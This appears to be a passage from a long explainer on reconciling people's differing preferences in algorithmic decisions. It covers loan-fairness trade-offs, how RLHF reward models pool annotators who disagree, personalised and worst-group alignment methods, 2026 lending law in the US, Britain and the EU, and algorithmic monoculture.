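| Policy | Lender's profit | Men's average gain | Women's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
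| A | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 98 | 55 | 45 |
| C | 74 | 35 | 35 |

The lender prefers A. The Rawlsian standard selects B, because women do best under it. The egalitarian standard selects C, which has no gap, although both groups are worse off than under A. A team that had agreed to "minimise the gap" might reconsider after seeing this table.

The contrast was similar in the German Credit data. When the lender could use different rules for different groups, it kept about 98% of its maximum gain under the Rawlsian standard, but less than 75% when it had to eliminate inequality between groups. With a single rule for everyone, the lender could not bring inequality close to zero without a substantial loss.

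All three teams had included the counterfactual test in their agreements. Separate rules for men and women fail that test for anyone whose score falls between the two cut-offs. If the teams had seen the trade-offs first, they would have known what they were giving up by including it. Even if they had then dropped the test, the law might have prevented the lender from using separate rules.

Gupta and colleagues also consider policies that use chance. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, everyone who scores 0.6 gets a loan and nobody who scores 0.4 does. A randomised rule might instead approve 73% of the first group and 27% of the second. Such rules can offer better compromises, particularly under the egalitarian standard, and need no information about gender.

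However, the benefit may not carry over to new applicants. One of the paper's metrics measures what share of the area between the worst and best imaginable trade-offs a set of policies covers. For single rules on the German Credit data, using chance raised this share from 0.18 to 0.35 in training, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 on test data. An applicant who loses the draw may also struggle to accept that someone with a lower score got a loan.

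The researchers chose the gains and losses in these experiments and describe them as illustrations of stakeholders' preferences. Nobody asked lenders or applicants about their preferences, and no group of stakeholders chose a policy from the charts. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people may contest the values and recommend involving them in the choice.

That would bring lenders into the negotiation, whereas everyone in the EARN teams took part as a potential applicant. Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025), in *Negotiating AI fairness*, point out that a bank may want a system to be impartial while its clients want it to consider their personal circumstances. They interviewed technical experts and social scientists, and held workshops with groups at risk of discrimination. They conclude that experts and lay people can negotiate properly only if the balance of power between them changes.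 A lender can estimate its losses from its own accounts, but it has to ask applicants how much a refusal harms them, and their answers will probably differ too.

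## Language models trained on feedback from people who disagree

Developers of language models collect feedback from thousands of people who never meet, so negotiation is rarely an option. They usually pool the feedback through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to give the chosen answers higher scores, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two answers' rewards, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that someone prefers A:

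P(A over B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

### How one reward model blends opinions

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about a sensitive subject. Sixty always prefer A, which is frank, and 40 always prefer B, which is gentler. The formula fits these comparisons best when it gives A a 60% chance of winning, which requires A's score to exceed B's by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The developer would get the same reward model from 100 people who all slightly prefer A and each pick it six times in ten. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use the term "mythical" for the user such a model represents.

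The next step can turn the blend into something close to majority rule. If the original language model gives A and B equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time, and the 40 people who prefer B almost never get it. A single reward model also can't predict more than 60% of these choices, whereas a separate model for each group could predict them all.

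### A third answer can change the winner

With more than two answers, pooling does not reliably follow the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if people compare every pair of answers equally often, the pooled reward ranks answers by Borda count, which here is the average share of comparisons an answer wins.

Suppose the developer adds C, an answer that avoids the question. The 60 people who like frankness rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

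| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (frank) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (gentle) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (evasive) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest reward, although 60 people still prefer A to B. The fitted rewards imply that 58% of people prefer B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model can explain every individual's choices but not the population's.

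Pooling feedback can be especially bad for a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of customers and 10 to the remaining 20%. Its average value is 1.2, but a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, not how much it matters to them. The information therefore loses 80% of its comparisons, and training makes the chatbot mention it less.

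Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Pooling generally recovers the right order if the disagreement acts like random noise that affects every answer equally. They also warn against giving more weight to strong preferences, because catering to people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

### How much pooling can cost

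Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio called distortion. It divides the best average benefit that any single model could give people by the average benefit they get from the trained model, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what they could have had. Each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and a number β describes how reliably people choose the answer that is worth more to them. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

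β/2 × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

When β is 5, people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but the limit is still about 2.5.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. In a group of 100 people, 20 value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 80 value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1 each. When the special answer is compared with another, the 20 nearly always choose it, but the 80 choose the other answer only 62% of the time because their preference is weak. Every pair of answers then splits almost 50–50, so the data seem to show no preference. But the special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others only 0.08. If there are many answers, the developer can do little better than guess which one is special.

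Standard RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Its worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, and it matches the limit exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise concludes that, apart from minor terms, no rule that uses only anonymous comparisons has a better worst case.

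Nash learning has a better worst case, but it is not better for every population. In the example with three answers, it would choose A, which beats each of the others by 60 to 40. If the 60 people like B almost as much as A, and the other 40 strongly dislike A, B would be the better choice overall. With only A and B available, Nash learning always chooses A because A wins the vote, so the 40 people never get the answer they prefer.

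The limit applies when each person makes a single comparison. If people make several and the developer records who made each one, a more elaborate method might detect that the same 20 people keep choosing the same answer. Keeping track of individuals is therefore useful even to a developer who plans to release only one model.

### Personal models, clusters and combined rewards

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, set out three ways to use such records.

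One approach gives each person a reward model but shares the part that describes the answers. This shared representation turns each answer into a short list of numbers, and each person has a list of weights, called a parameter vector. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives that person's reward. Suppose the representation scores answers for frankness and gentleness, giving (0.9, 0.2) to answer A and (0.3, 0.8) to answer B. Someone with weights of (2, 1) gives A a reward of 2.0 and B 1.4, while someone with weights of (1, 2) gives A 1.3 and B 1.9. Averaging their weights gives both answers 1.65, a tie, even though the first person prefers A and the second prefers B. In practice, the developer learns the representation from everyone's comparisons, and its numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

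Sharing the representation greatly reduces the amount of data needed. If a language model describes each answer with 4,096 numbers and the representation condenses them to 10, each person's model needs only 10 weights. A newcomer can reuse the representation and supply just enough comparisons to fit those weights. The theory assumes that the original participants' weights are diverse enough to reveal everything the representation has to capture. If none of them cared about religious language, for example, the representation may leave it out, and a newcomer who does care will get a poor model.

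Another approach is to group people into clusters and train a reward model for each cluster. The software assigns each person to the cluster whose model best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people now in its cluster, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. This takes less compute than fine-tuning a language model for every person, but it still blends the views of people within a cluster.

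The developer can also learn a reward model for each person and combine them into one with a social choice rule. Unlike the food charity's models, which vote on every donation, these are combined before the language model's training, and only one language model results. Park and colleagues use a family of rules in which α sets how much the least satisfied people count:

combined reward = (1/α) × ln(average of e^(α × rᵢ))

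Here rᵢ is person i's reward for an answer. As α approaches 0, the rule becomes a plain average. As α becomes very negative, the combined reward approaches the lowest individual reward, and as α becomes very large, it approaches the highest. If three people give one answer rewards of 3, 3 and 0, and all give another answer 1.5, the first answer has the higher average, 2 compared with 1.5. With α at −1, the second has the higher combined reward, 1.5 compared with about 1.0.

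These sums treat one person's reward of 3 as equal to another's, which comparisons alone cannot justify. In a Bradley-Terry model, a large difference in reward between two responses means that a person consistently chooses one over the other. Someone who consistently prefers British spelling may care about it much less than another person cares about slurs, even if the second person's choices are less consistent.

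### A closer fit or more data

Personal models reduce bias, the error from applying other people's preferences to someone who does not share them. But they increase variance, the error from having little data. Suppose someone prefers frank answers 80% of the time, and the population average is 60%. A pooled model is wrong about this person by 20 percentage points, however much data it has. An estimate from the person's own choices has a typical error of 20 points after 4 comparisons, 10 points after 16, and 4 points after 100.

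For someone whose true figure is 65%, the pooled model is off by only five points, and a personalised model would need about 90 of that person's comparisons to be as accurate. The people who differ most from the average therefore need the fewest comparisons before a personalised model serves them better. Real reward models cover many subjects, so both people would need to make far more comparisons.

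Training one model for each cluster of people falls between training a single global model and training a model for each person. Park and colleagues derived a bound on the total error, in which adding clusters reduces bias but increases variance. The best number of clusters depends on how much people differ and how much feedback each person gives.

Their own test used a lot of feedback from very few people. From a dataset of paired summaries of Reddit posts, they kept the five workers who had made the most comparisons, with 5,373 training comparisons each. At 30 seconds per comparison, that would take each person about 45 hours. With an 8-billion-parameter model, both the personal models and the two-cluster version predicted the workers' choices significantly better than one pooled model. The personal models did well only when part of the language model was retrained, and did worse when only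 a final layer was trained.

### Gains in newer experiments

A smaller test found almost no gain from training separate models for different groups of workers. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (January 2026), Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha used data from 21 workers in the same Reddit dataset and a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The pooled reward model picked the preferred summary in 52.1% of test cases. When they split the workers into two clusters and trained a model for each, the two models scored 53.2% and 52.7%.

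Chance is 50%, so none of these models had learned much about what anyone wanted. Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that the cluster models fit their groups better, but they report no significance test. They also do not split the pooled model's score by cluster, so it may also have scored 53% on one of them. The result is weak evidence about personalisation in general, because models that barely predict anyone's choices are a poor test of whether two models are better than one.

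In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) found a clearer gain with only one comparison per person. Their method trains a single model that takes a user's groups as input and can answer differently for each combination. The groups can overlap, as with women and people over 60. The model is trained to give answers that no fixed alternative would beat by much in a vote within any group.

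The researchers tested this by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which treats everyone alike. That group therefore got roughly 93% of the benefit of its own best fixed choice, up from 78%. Distortion was lower than under Nash learning in every group they evaluated.

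Coffee may be an unusually easy case, because people who share a taste can have the same cup. The method's advantage depends on how well group membership predicts preferences. If most members of a group share a favourite answer, the group can get almost its full possible benefit, but if membership doesn't predict preferences, the worst case is no better than with pooling. Small groups also require large samples. To give the same guarantee to a group that makes up 5% of the population, a study needs about 20 times as many participants in total as it does for the whole population.

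People disagree about harm at least as much as they disagree about style. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement in two datasets using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.24 for 350 items that 123 people each rated for safety, and 0.29 for 1,500 items rated for offensiveness.

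*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who judged qualities such as toxicity and stereotypical bias. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. When the researchers fine-tuned models on different groups' preferences, the models behaved differently. This shows that a model can learn something from each group's feedback, but not that each group would be happier with its own model.

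Groups can also disagree about what a safe answer looks like. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found differences over whether a chatbot should gently redirect a user, refuse outright or give practical advice when the stakes are high. But some rules that seemed unique to one group led to the same verdicts the other group reached by different rules. A developer who built a separate model for each group because of such rules would split the data without any benefit.

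Majority labels hide these disagreements from the model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, and suggests that training on majority votes makes models overconfident about these posts. Its authors expect reward models to have the same problem but have not tested this. Each post had only three annotators, so they also could not tell whether a two-to-one split reflected different values or one person's misreading.

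### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who can release only one model may still want to protect a minority. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed maximising the reward of whichever group is worst off. The method clusters people into groups and learns a reward model for each group. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest reward from the current language model and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

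They first showed what happens to a minority in a pooled reward model, using GPT-4 to play annotators with two opposing sets of preferences:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The reward model loses most of its accuracy in predicting the minority's choices by the time the minority is outnumbered two to one. At ten to one, its predictions are worse than a coin flip, because it has learned preferences that are often the opposite of the minority's.

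Chakraborty and colleagues then compared language models by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of the original model. Across three pairs of groups, the worst-off rule raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points over pooling feedback at ten to one, majority to minority, without lowering the majority's win rate. However, they apparently trained their own model on equal numbers from each group, and the gain for the same minority groups over pooling at one to one was 2 to 8 points. They used only 50 test prompts, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Simulated annotators with tidy, opposite preferences are also easier to cluster than real people.

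In the example with 60 people who like A and 40 who like B, suppose everyone gets a reward of 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other. The worst-off rule gives each answer half the time, which lowers the average reward from 0.6 to 0.5. It would still give each answer half the time if 99 people liked A and one liked B. If there were another answer that everyone valued at 0.7, the rule would always choose it.

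Ignoring group size helps when the small group is the target of abuse, but it is a problem when that group enjoys abusing others. The rule does not distinguish between these cases, so a developer who uses it to reduce offensive answers still has to decide which groups count.

### When people misreport their preferences

Many methods of merging opinions give people a reason to exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this problem from the Borda count. In the example with three answers, B has the highest reward. But if 21 of the 60 people who like frankness pretend to prefer the evasive C to B, B's average falls from 70% to 59.5%, and their favourite, A, wins with 60%. They risk little by lying, because C has no chance of winning.

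Park and colleagues give an example in which one person can get the result they want by misreporting their preference. People state how strongly they favour each of two answers, as percentages. The rule takes the lowest percentage that each answer receives and rescales the two to add up to 100%. Everyone favours the second answer by 80% to 20%, except one person who favours the first by 60% to 40%. If all are honest, the lowest figures are 20% and 40%, and the result is 33% to 67%. If the dissenter claims to favour the first answer by 87% to 13%, the lowest figures are 20% and 13%, and the result is 60% to 40%, which is the dissenter's true preference, no matter how many people disagree.

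Their remedy adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory, charging people for the effect of their reports on others. The developer chooses the result that minimises the total distance from everyone's reports. Each person then pays the amount by which including their report increases the others' total distance from the chosen result.

Suppose three people give the first answer 60%, 20% and 20%, and distance means the squared difference. The result is the average, 33%. These are the dissenter's costs, with percentages written as decimals:

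| Dissenter's report | Result | Distance from true view | Payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 33% | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 100% (exaggerated) | 47% | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

A dissenter who exaggerates brings the result closer to their own view but loses more than they gain. Park and colleagues proved that honesty is the best strategy under this scheme, whatever the others report.

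The proof assumes that people weigh money against the result as the formula specifies. The scheme also charges people with minority opinions more. In the example, the honest dissenter pays 0.036 while each of the other two pays 0.009, because an unusual opinion moves the result further. If a developer charged annotators this way, or docked their pay, people with unusual views might stop taking part. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that AI companies could build it into annotators' pay, but they did not try the scheme with real annotators.

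Other methods reduce the gain from lying without using payments. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their stated preferences, so nobody gains by misstating them. In the example with two answers, it would give A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. The paper also describes a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that takes a median of the models fitted to individual annotators. An extreme report can't easily move a median, but in the example with three people the median would be 20% whether or not the dissenter was honest. Fully separate personal models avoid the problem, since people who lie to their own model only get worse answers.

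### Feedback from many countries

Even honest people can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), a team led by researchers at Meta, argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this is the main obstacle to learning diverse preferences. They asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that expressed different values. For instance, one person writing about a loss may want an answer that mentions faith, while another may want a secular one.

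Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of them. The models leaned heavily towards secular values and self-expression. When the researchers generated four answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Standard training methods then failed to learn a preference for such values, because people rarely had the chance to choose an answer that expressed them.

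To correct this, the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer to 60%. A single model prompted this way produced more useful training data than 21 models sampled in the usual way. A developer who builds personalised models from the usual kind of data may therefore find little difference between people and wrongly conclude that they agree.

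Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries. The median annotator contributed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, an earlier dataset. That is a big improvement for studying individuals, but still a small fraction of the 5,373 comparisons per worker in Park and colleagues' test. With this much data, clusters or a shared representation are more realistic than a separate model for each person.

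Generating the feedback from surveys is another way to reach more countries. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn the survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. They fine-tuned a separate model for each of five countries and compared its answers with the country's scores on nine cultural dimensions. The country models reduced the average error by up to 27.7% compared with strong baselines.

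The baselines included the untuned model, models told which country the user came from, and a model trained on Community Alignment. None was trained on the new data from all the countries together, so the experiment does not show how much of the country models' advantage came from separating the countries. In another test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the country models' answers more typical of their national values. Agarwal and colleagues asked them what was typical of their country, not what they preferred. A model for India still pools many people's views, so an Indian with minority views may be no better served by it than by a global model.

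### Writing one set of rules with the public

Members of the public can also vote on a chatbot's rules instead of its answers. Anthropic tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe how about 1,000 Americans proposed rules on the online platform Polis and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers turned the rules with broad support into a constitution, a written list of principles that a language model uses to judge answers during training.

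The platform sorts voters into groups by how they vote and favours proposals that every group supports. Its consensus score multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A rule with 95% support in one group and 30% in another scores 0.29, while a rule with 70% in both scores 0.49. Group size does not affect the score, so a large group cannot push a rule through alone.

The resulting model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic, and it did about as well on language and mathematics. The improvement could come from particular rules rather than the way the researchers combined people's views, since the comparison changed both. The comparison also included no personalised models.

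Selecting rules by consensus avoids imposing one group's view on another, but it leaves out the questions that divide people most. If one group wants frank answers about sensitive subjects and another wants gentle ones, neither preference becomes a rule in the constitution. The chatbot's answers on those subjects will then depend on its other rules and its earlier training.

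## Where each person can have a model and where one decision must serve everyone

A chatbot developer can let each user choose between frank and gentle answers, because the person who picks the setting also reads the answers. A lender can't do the same, because the woman with the new job gets only one decision, and neither of the customers who disagree about it bears the consequences.

Whether anyone can deploy personalised models depends mainly on whom the models' decisions affect. A comment filter mostly affects the reader who set it. If it hides a harmless joke, only that reader misses it, so two readers who disagree about what is toxic can each have the filter they want. In lending, the model mostly decides applications from people other than those who give feedback.

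A participant's loan model can still serve as a vote, like the models in the food donation study, or as evidence. For example, a lender could run the participants' models alongside its own and send a loan officer the files on which the models disagree most. The officer would know that a refusal is contested. But the lender would have to decide how much disagreement triggers a review and what the officer should do about it.

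Letting applicants pick the model that judges them would not avoid the problem. Suppose 100 people apply. The first customer's model would approve 60 of them, the second customer's would approve 50, and 35 would be approved by both. Applicants who know the results will pick a model that approves them if there is one, so the lender will make 75 loans. This has the same effect as letting either customer overturn a refusal. With 66 models to choose from, as in the second loan study, almost everyone might find one that approves them.

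### Filters that silence and assistants that hire

Personal filters can harm other people when they hide a group's speech. Suppose a filter mistakes a minority's dialect for abuse. If 30 of a forum's 1,000 readers choose this filter, the dialect's speakers lose 3% of their audience. If the forum turns the filter on by default and 900 readers never change the setting, the speakers lose 90%. Each reader can still switch it off, but in practice the forum has made one decision for nearly everybody, and the speakers have a strong claim to a say in it.

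A person's choices also affect other people if the platform reuses them. When a reader hides a post, for example, a site might assume that others would dislike it too and rank it lower for everyone. Readers who thought they were adjusting only their own feeds would then be helping to decide what everyone sees.

An assistant that screens job applicants may be trained on one manager's feedback and used only by that manager, but its decisions affect applicants, who cannot see or change its settings. If a company has 20 managers, each with their own assistant, an applicant's chances depend on which manager opens the file. The company therefore needs one standard for choosing people, even if each manager's assistant summarises CVs in a different style. The same assistant can freely follow the manager's tastes when it picks a restaurant for the manager's lunch.

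### One lender under three sets of rules

Suppose a commercial bank offers personal loans and mortgages in New Jersey, Britain and Germany. It has collected fairness feedback from customers and wants to know how it may use that feedback.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have exercised certain consumer rights. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. A lender cannot apply one customer's standard of fairness to men and another's to women.

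It could not follow some of the feedback in the loan studies either. On average, the 58 participants in the first study wanted marital status to count for more. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), age is the only protected characteristic that a statistical scoring system may use as a variable, and it must not count against elderly applicants. This rules out both giving marital status more weight and adding a bonus to women's scores.

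Rules that never mention a protected characteristic are harder to classify. For example, the rule described earlier, against lending to anyone with less than a year in their job, excludes more young applicants than older ones. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, the principle that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. The bank would have had to show that the rule met a legitimate business need, and that no less unequal alternative could reasonably meet that need as well. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the July 2026 change, describes this test in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

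Under that test, participants' models could have had legal value. If the first customer's model predicted repayment just as well and refused fewer young people, a rejected applicant could have cited it as the less unequal alternative.

The new Regulation B, in force since 21 July 2026, states that ECOA does not provide for an effects test. A neutral criterion is now unlawful only if the lender uses it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. The one-year rule is therefore safe under the regulation unless the bank adopted it to keep young people out. Because intent to advantage a group also counts, a bank that picked one customer's model in order to approve more women might be taking a legal risk, even if the model never used gender.

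Lenders could previously set up special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The change also bars commercial lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes, so the bank could not create a loan programme for women to offset unequal pay.

Federal agencies had largely stopped enforcing disparate impact anyway. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used the principle in supervision or enforcement, according to the law firm Venable (*CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

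The principle still applies under other laws. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it applies under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, so the bank's mortgages may face a stricter test than its personal loans. Some states also have their own versions, including New Jersey, which adopted a detailed rule covering home lending in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block that rule in September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's main argument, which is that the surest way to comply is to take race into account, and federal law forbids that. No judge had ruled on the case when Romero wrote.

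Regulation B may change again. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the amendments, and two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Mondaq's legal commentary *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep checking for disparate impact, which seems prudent for a bank that also sells mortgages.

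In Britain, the bank must comply with the *Equality Act 2010*. The UK Supreme Court explained the Act's two main prohibitions in a 2017 judgment published by The National Archives. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that isn't aimed at a group but puts its members at a disadvantage. A lower cut-off for women would normally be direct discrimination against men, though the Act allows some proportionate measures to help disadvantaged groups.

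The one-year rule could be indirect discrimination if, for example, women more often have short employment records because they took time off to raise children. The bank could defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as limiting defaults. A participant's model that limited defaults equally well with a smaller gap would weaken that defence, so in Britain such models can still matter as evidence. However, the Act lets lenders use age to assess risk if they rely on relevant and trustworthy information. It does not protect people from discrimination for being married when they buy services.

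Britain has no separate fairness rules for AI in lending. According to the law firm MFMac (2026), the financial regulator's review of AI lists algorithmic bias as a risk, but the regulator intends to address it through its existing Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for customers.

In Germany, the bank's model will also fall under the EU AI Act, which classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. An amendment postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, developers will have to examine their data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The bank will have to assess the model's likely effects on people's rights before first using it, and explain individual decisions to applicants who ask.

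The AI Act does not set a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups. It leaves existing discrimination law to determine who may be treated differently. EU law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by sex or race in services, so a lower cut-off for women is hard to defend there as well.

Developers often aim for a demographic parity ratio of 0.8, but meeting it is not a legal safe harbour in any of the three places. The figure comes from US hiring guidelines, and neither version of Regulation B includes it. If a panel of customers agreed on 0.8, that would not settle the bank's legal position.

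None of these laws requires the bank to ask applicants what they consider fair. The AI Act comes closest, but its preamble only suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups when they assess a system's effects. Consultation also does not guarantee influence. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposed changes to Regulation B, then adopted the changes as proposed.

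### A shared minimum with personal settings above it

Where people experience the results of their own settings, a developer can fix a minimum for everyone and let each person choose the rest. The social network Bluesky introduced such a system in March 2024. The company's own moderation service applies to everyone who uses its app and removes illegal content and some other material. Other people and organisations can run services that label posts and accounts. Users subscribe to the services they trust and decide whether each label should hide a post, add a warning or do nothing. Adults can also relax the settings for some of Bluesky's own labels, such as those for sexual content.

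The main attraction is that a minority does not need the majority to agree. People who face harassment because of their religion can run a labelling service that flags it, even if most users see nothing wrong with the posts. Jury learning could also work this way, with each reader composing a jury for their own screen instead of a moderator composing one for the whole platform.

But hiding a post protects only the person who would have read it. If someone publishes a woman's home address and urges people to visit her, a filter on her own account does not make her safer. Such posts belong in the shared minimum because the harm comes from other people reading them. A platform that recognises more harm to third parties can therefore leave less to personal settings. This brings back the original disagreement, since groups may differ over whether a post is incitement or political speech.

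Labelling services also have power over people who never chose them. If a popular service labels an account as spam by mistake, every subscriber who hides spam stops seeing that account. The account's owner can appeal to the service, but its volunteers may have little time or reason to respond. Changing personal settings also takes effort, so the defaults will determine what most people see.

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes a similar structure for language models. Governments set the outer limits, such as a ban on illegal content. The company that provides the model adds its own restrictions, and users tailor the model within both sets of limits. A user could ask for blunt answers or a religious perspective, but could not switch off a legal ban.

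When the paper came out, it was unclear how a product as large as ChatGPT could learn from each user's feedback. Sharing most of a reward model between users, as described in the previous section, has since made this look more practical. Deciding what belongs in each layer is harder. The paper lists polarisation as a risk of personalisation, and a model that always confirms its user's political views can add to polarisation without breaking any law. Satisfaction scores would not reveal this problem, because each such user may be satisfied while the effects fall on everyone else.

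For the bank, most of the structure is shared and only a small part is personal. Discrimination law sets the outer limits, and the bank's lending policy sets narrower ones within them. The applicant can choose only what affects nobody else, such as the repayment date or the language of the explanation.

A more useful personal choice could be whether to add facts that the bank's standard form leaves out. The woman with the new job could show that she did the same work for another firm for nine years, which might settle the two customers' disagreement without changing either one's standard of fairness. But the bank might come to expect the extra facts and treat applicants who keep their records private as worse risks.

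### Several lenders with different models

Lenders could also use different models, with each applying its own to all its applicants. Both customers' standards would then be in use, at different banks, and the woman could try a second lender if the first refused her.

The opposite is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same model or closely related ones. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes monoculture as a bottleneck that can lock people out of many opportunities at once. One reason it gives for monoculture is that few decision-makers can afford to build their own systems.

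Suppose a model wrongly refuses one in five applicants who would repay. If three lenders share it, all three refuse those applicants. If the lenders use three models with the same error rate but independent errors, only 0.8% of applicants who would repay are refused by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Independent errors also make it easier for people who would default to get a loan. If each model wrongly approves one in five of them, about 49% are approved by at least one lender, compared with 20% when the lenders share a model.

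Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that calculations like this are misleading because they assume each lender keeps its threshold fixed. Under that assumption, more people get loans with separate models only because lenders make more loans. If lenders have a fixed amount of money, they would have to raise their thresholds with separate models to stay within budget. The same number of people would then go without loans as with a shared model, though who they are would change.

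The argument is strong for jobs, Hedden and Raghavan's main subject, but they extend it to lending only as a first approximation. A bank that finds more applicants who are likely to repay can often raise more money to lend to them, so separate models may somewhat increase the number of loans. But a lender that attracts people whom every other model correctly rejected will lose money and tighten its standards. The true effect is probably between the two calculations.

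Variety can also exclude the same person repeatedly. In an example adapted from Hedden and Raghavan, two lenders can each make one loan, and three people apply. One lender ranks them Ann, Ben, Cara, while the other ranks them Cara, Ben, Ann. Ann and Cara get the loans, and Ben gets nothing although both lenders rank him second. If both lenders reverse their rankings the next year, Ben still gets nothing. If both lenders instead used the first lender's ranking and reversed it the next year, Cara would be left out in the first year and Ann in the second.

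Separate models may not differ much in practice. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found experimentally that sharing training data reliably made the same people lose out more often across models, and that the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Lenders that buy data from the same credit agencies could therefore refuse many of the same people even if each trains its own model. Comparing approval rates between groups might not reveal this, because the people refused everywhere need not share a protected characteristic.

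Variety can also improve accuracy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than any one firm's own method. Two firms with separate methods bring more information to the market than two firms that repeat the same errors. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the known losses are modest when firms can choose their methods, since a firm can profit by finding good applicants whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

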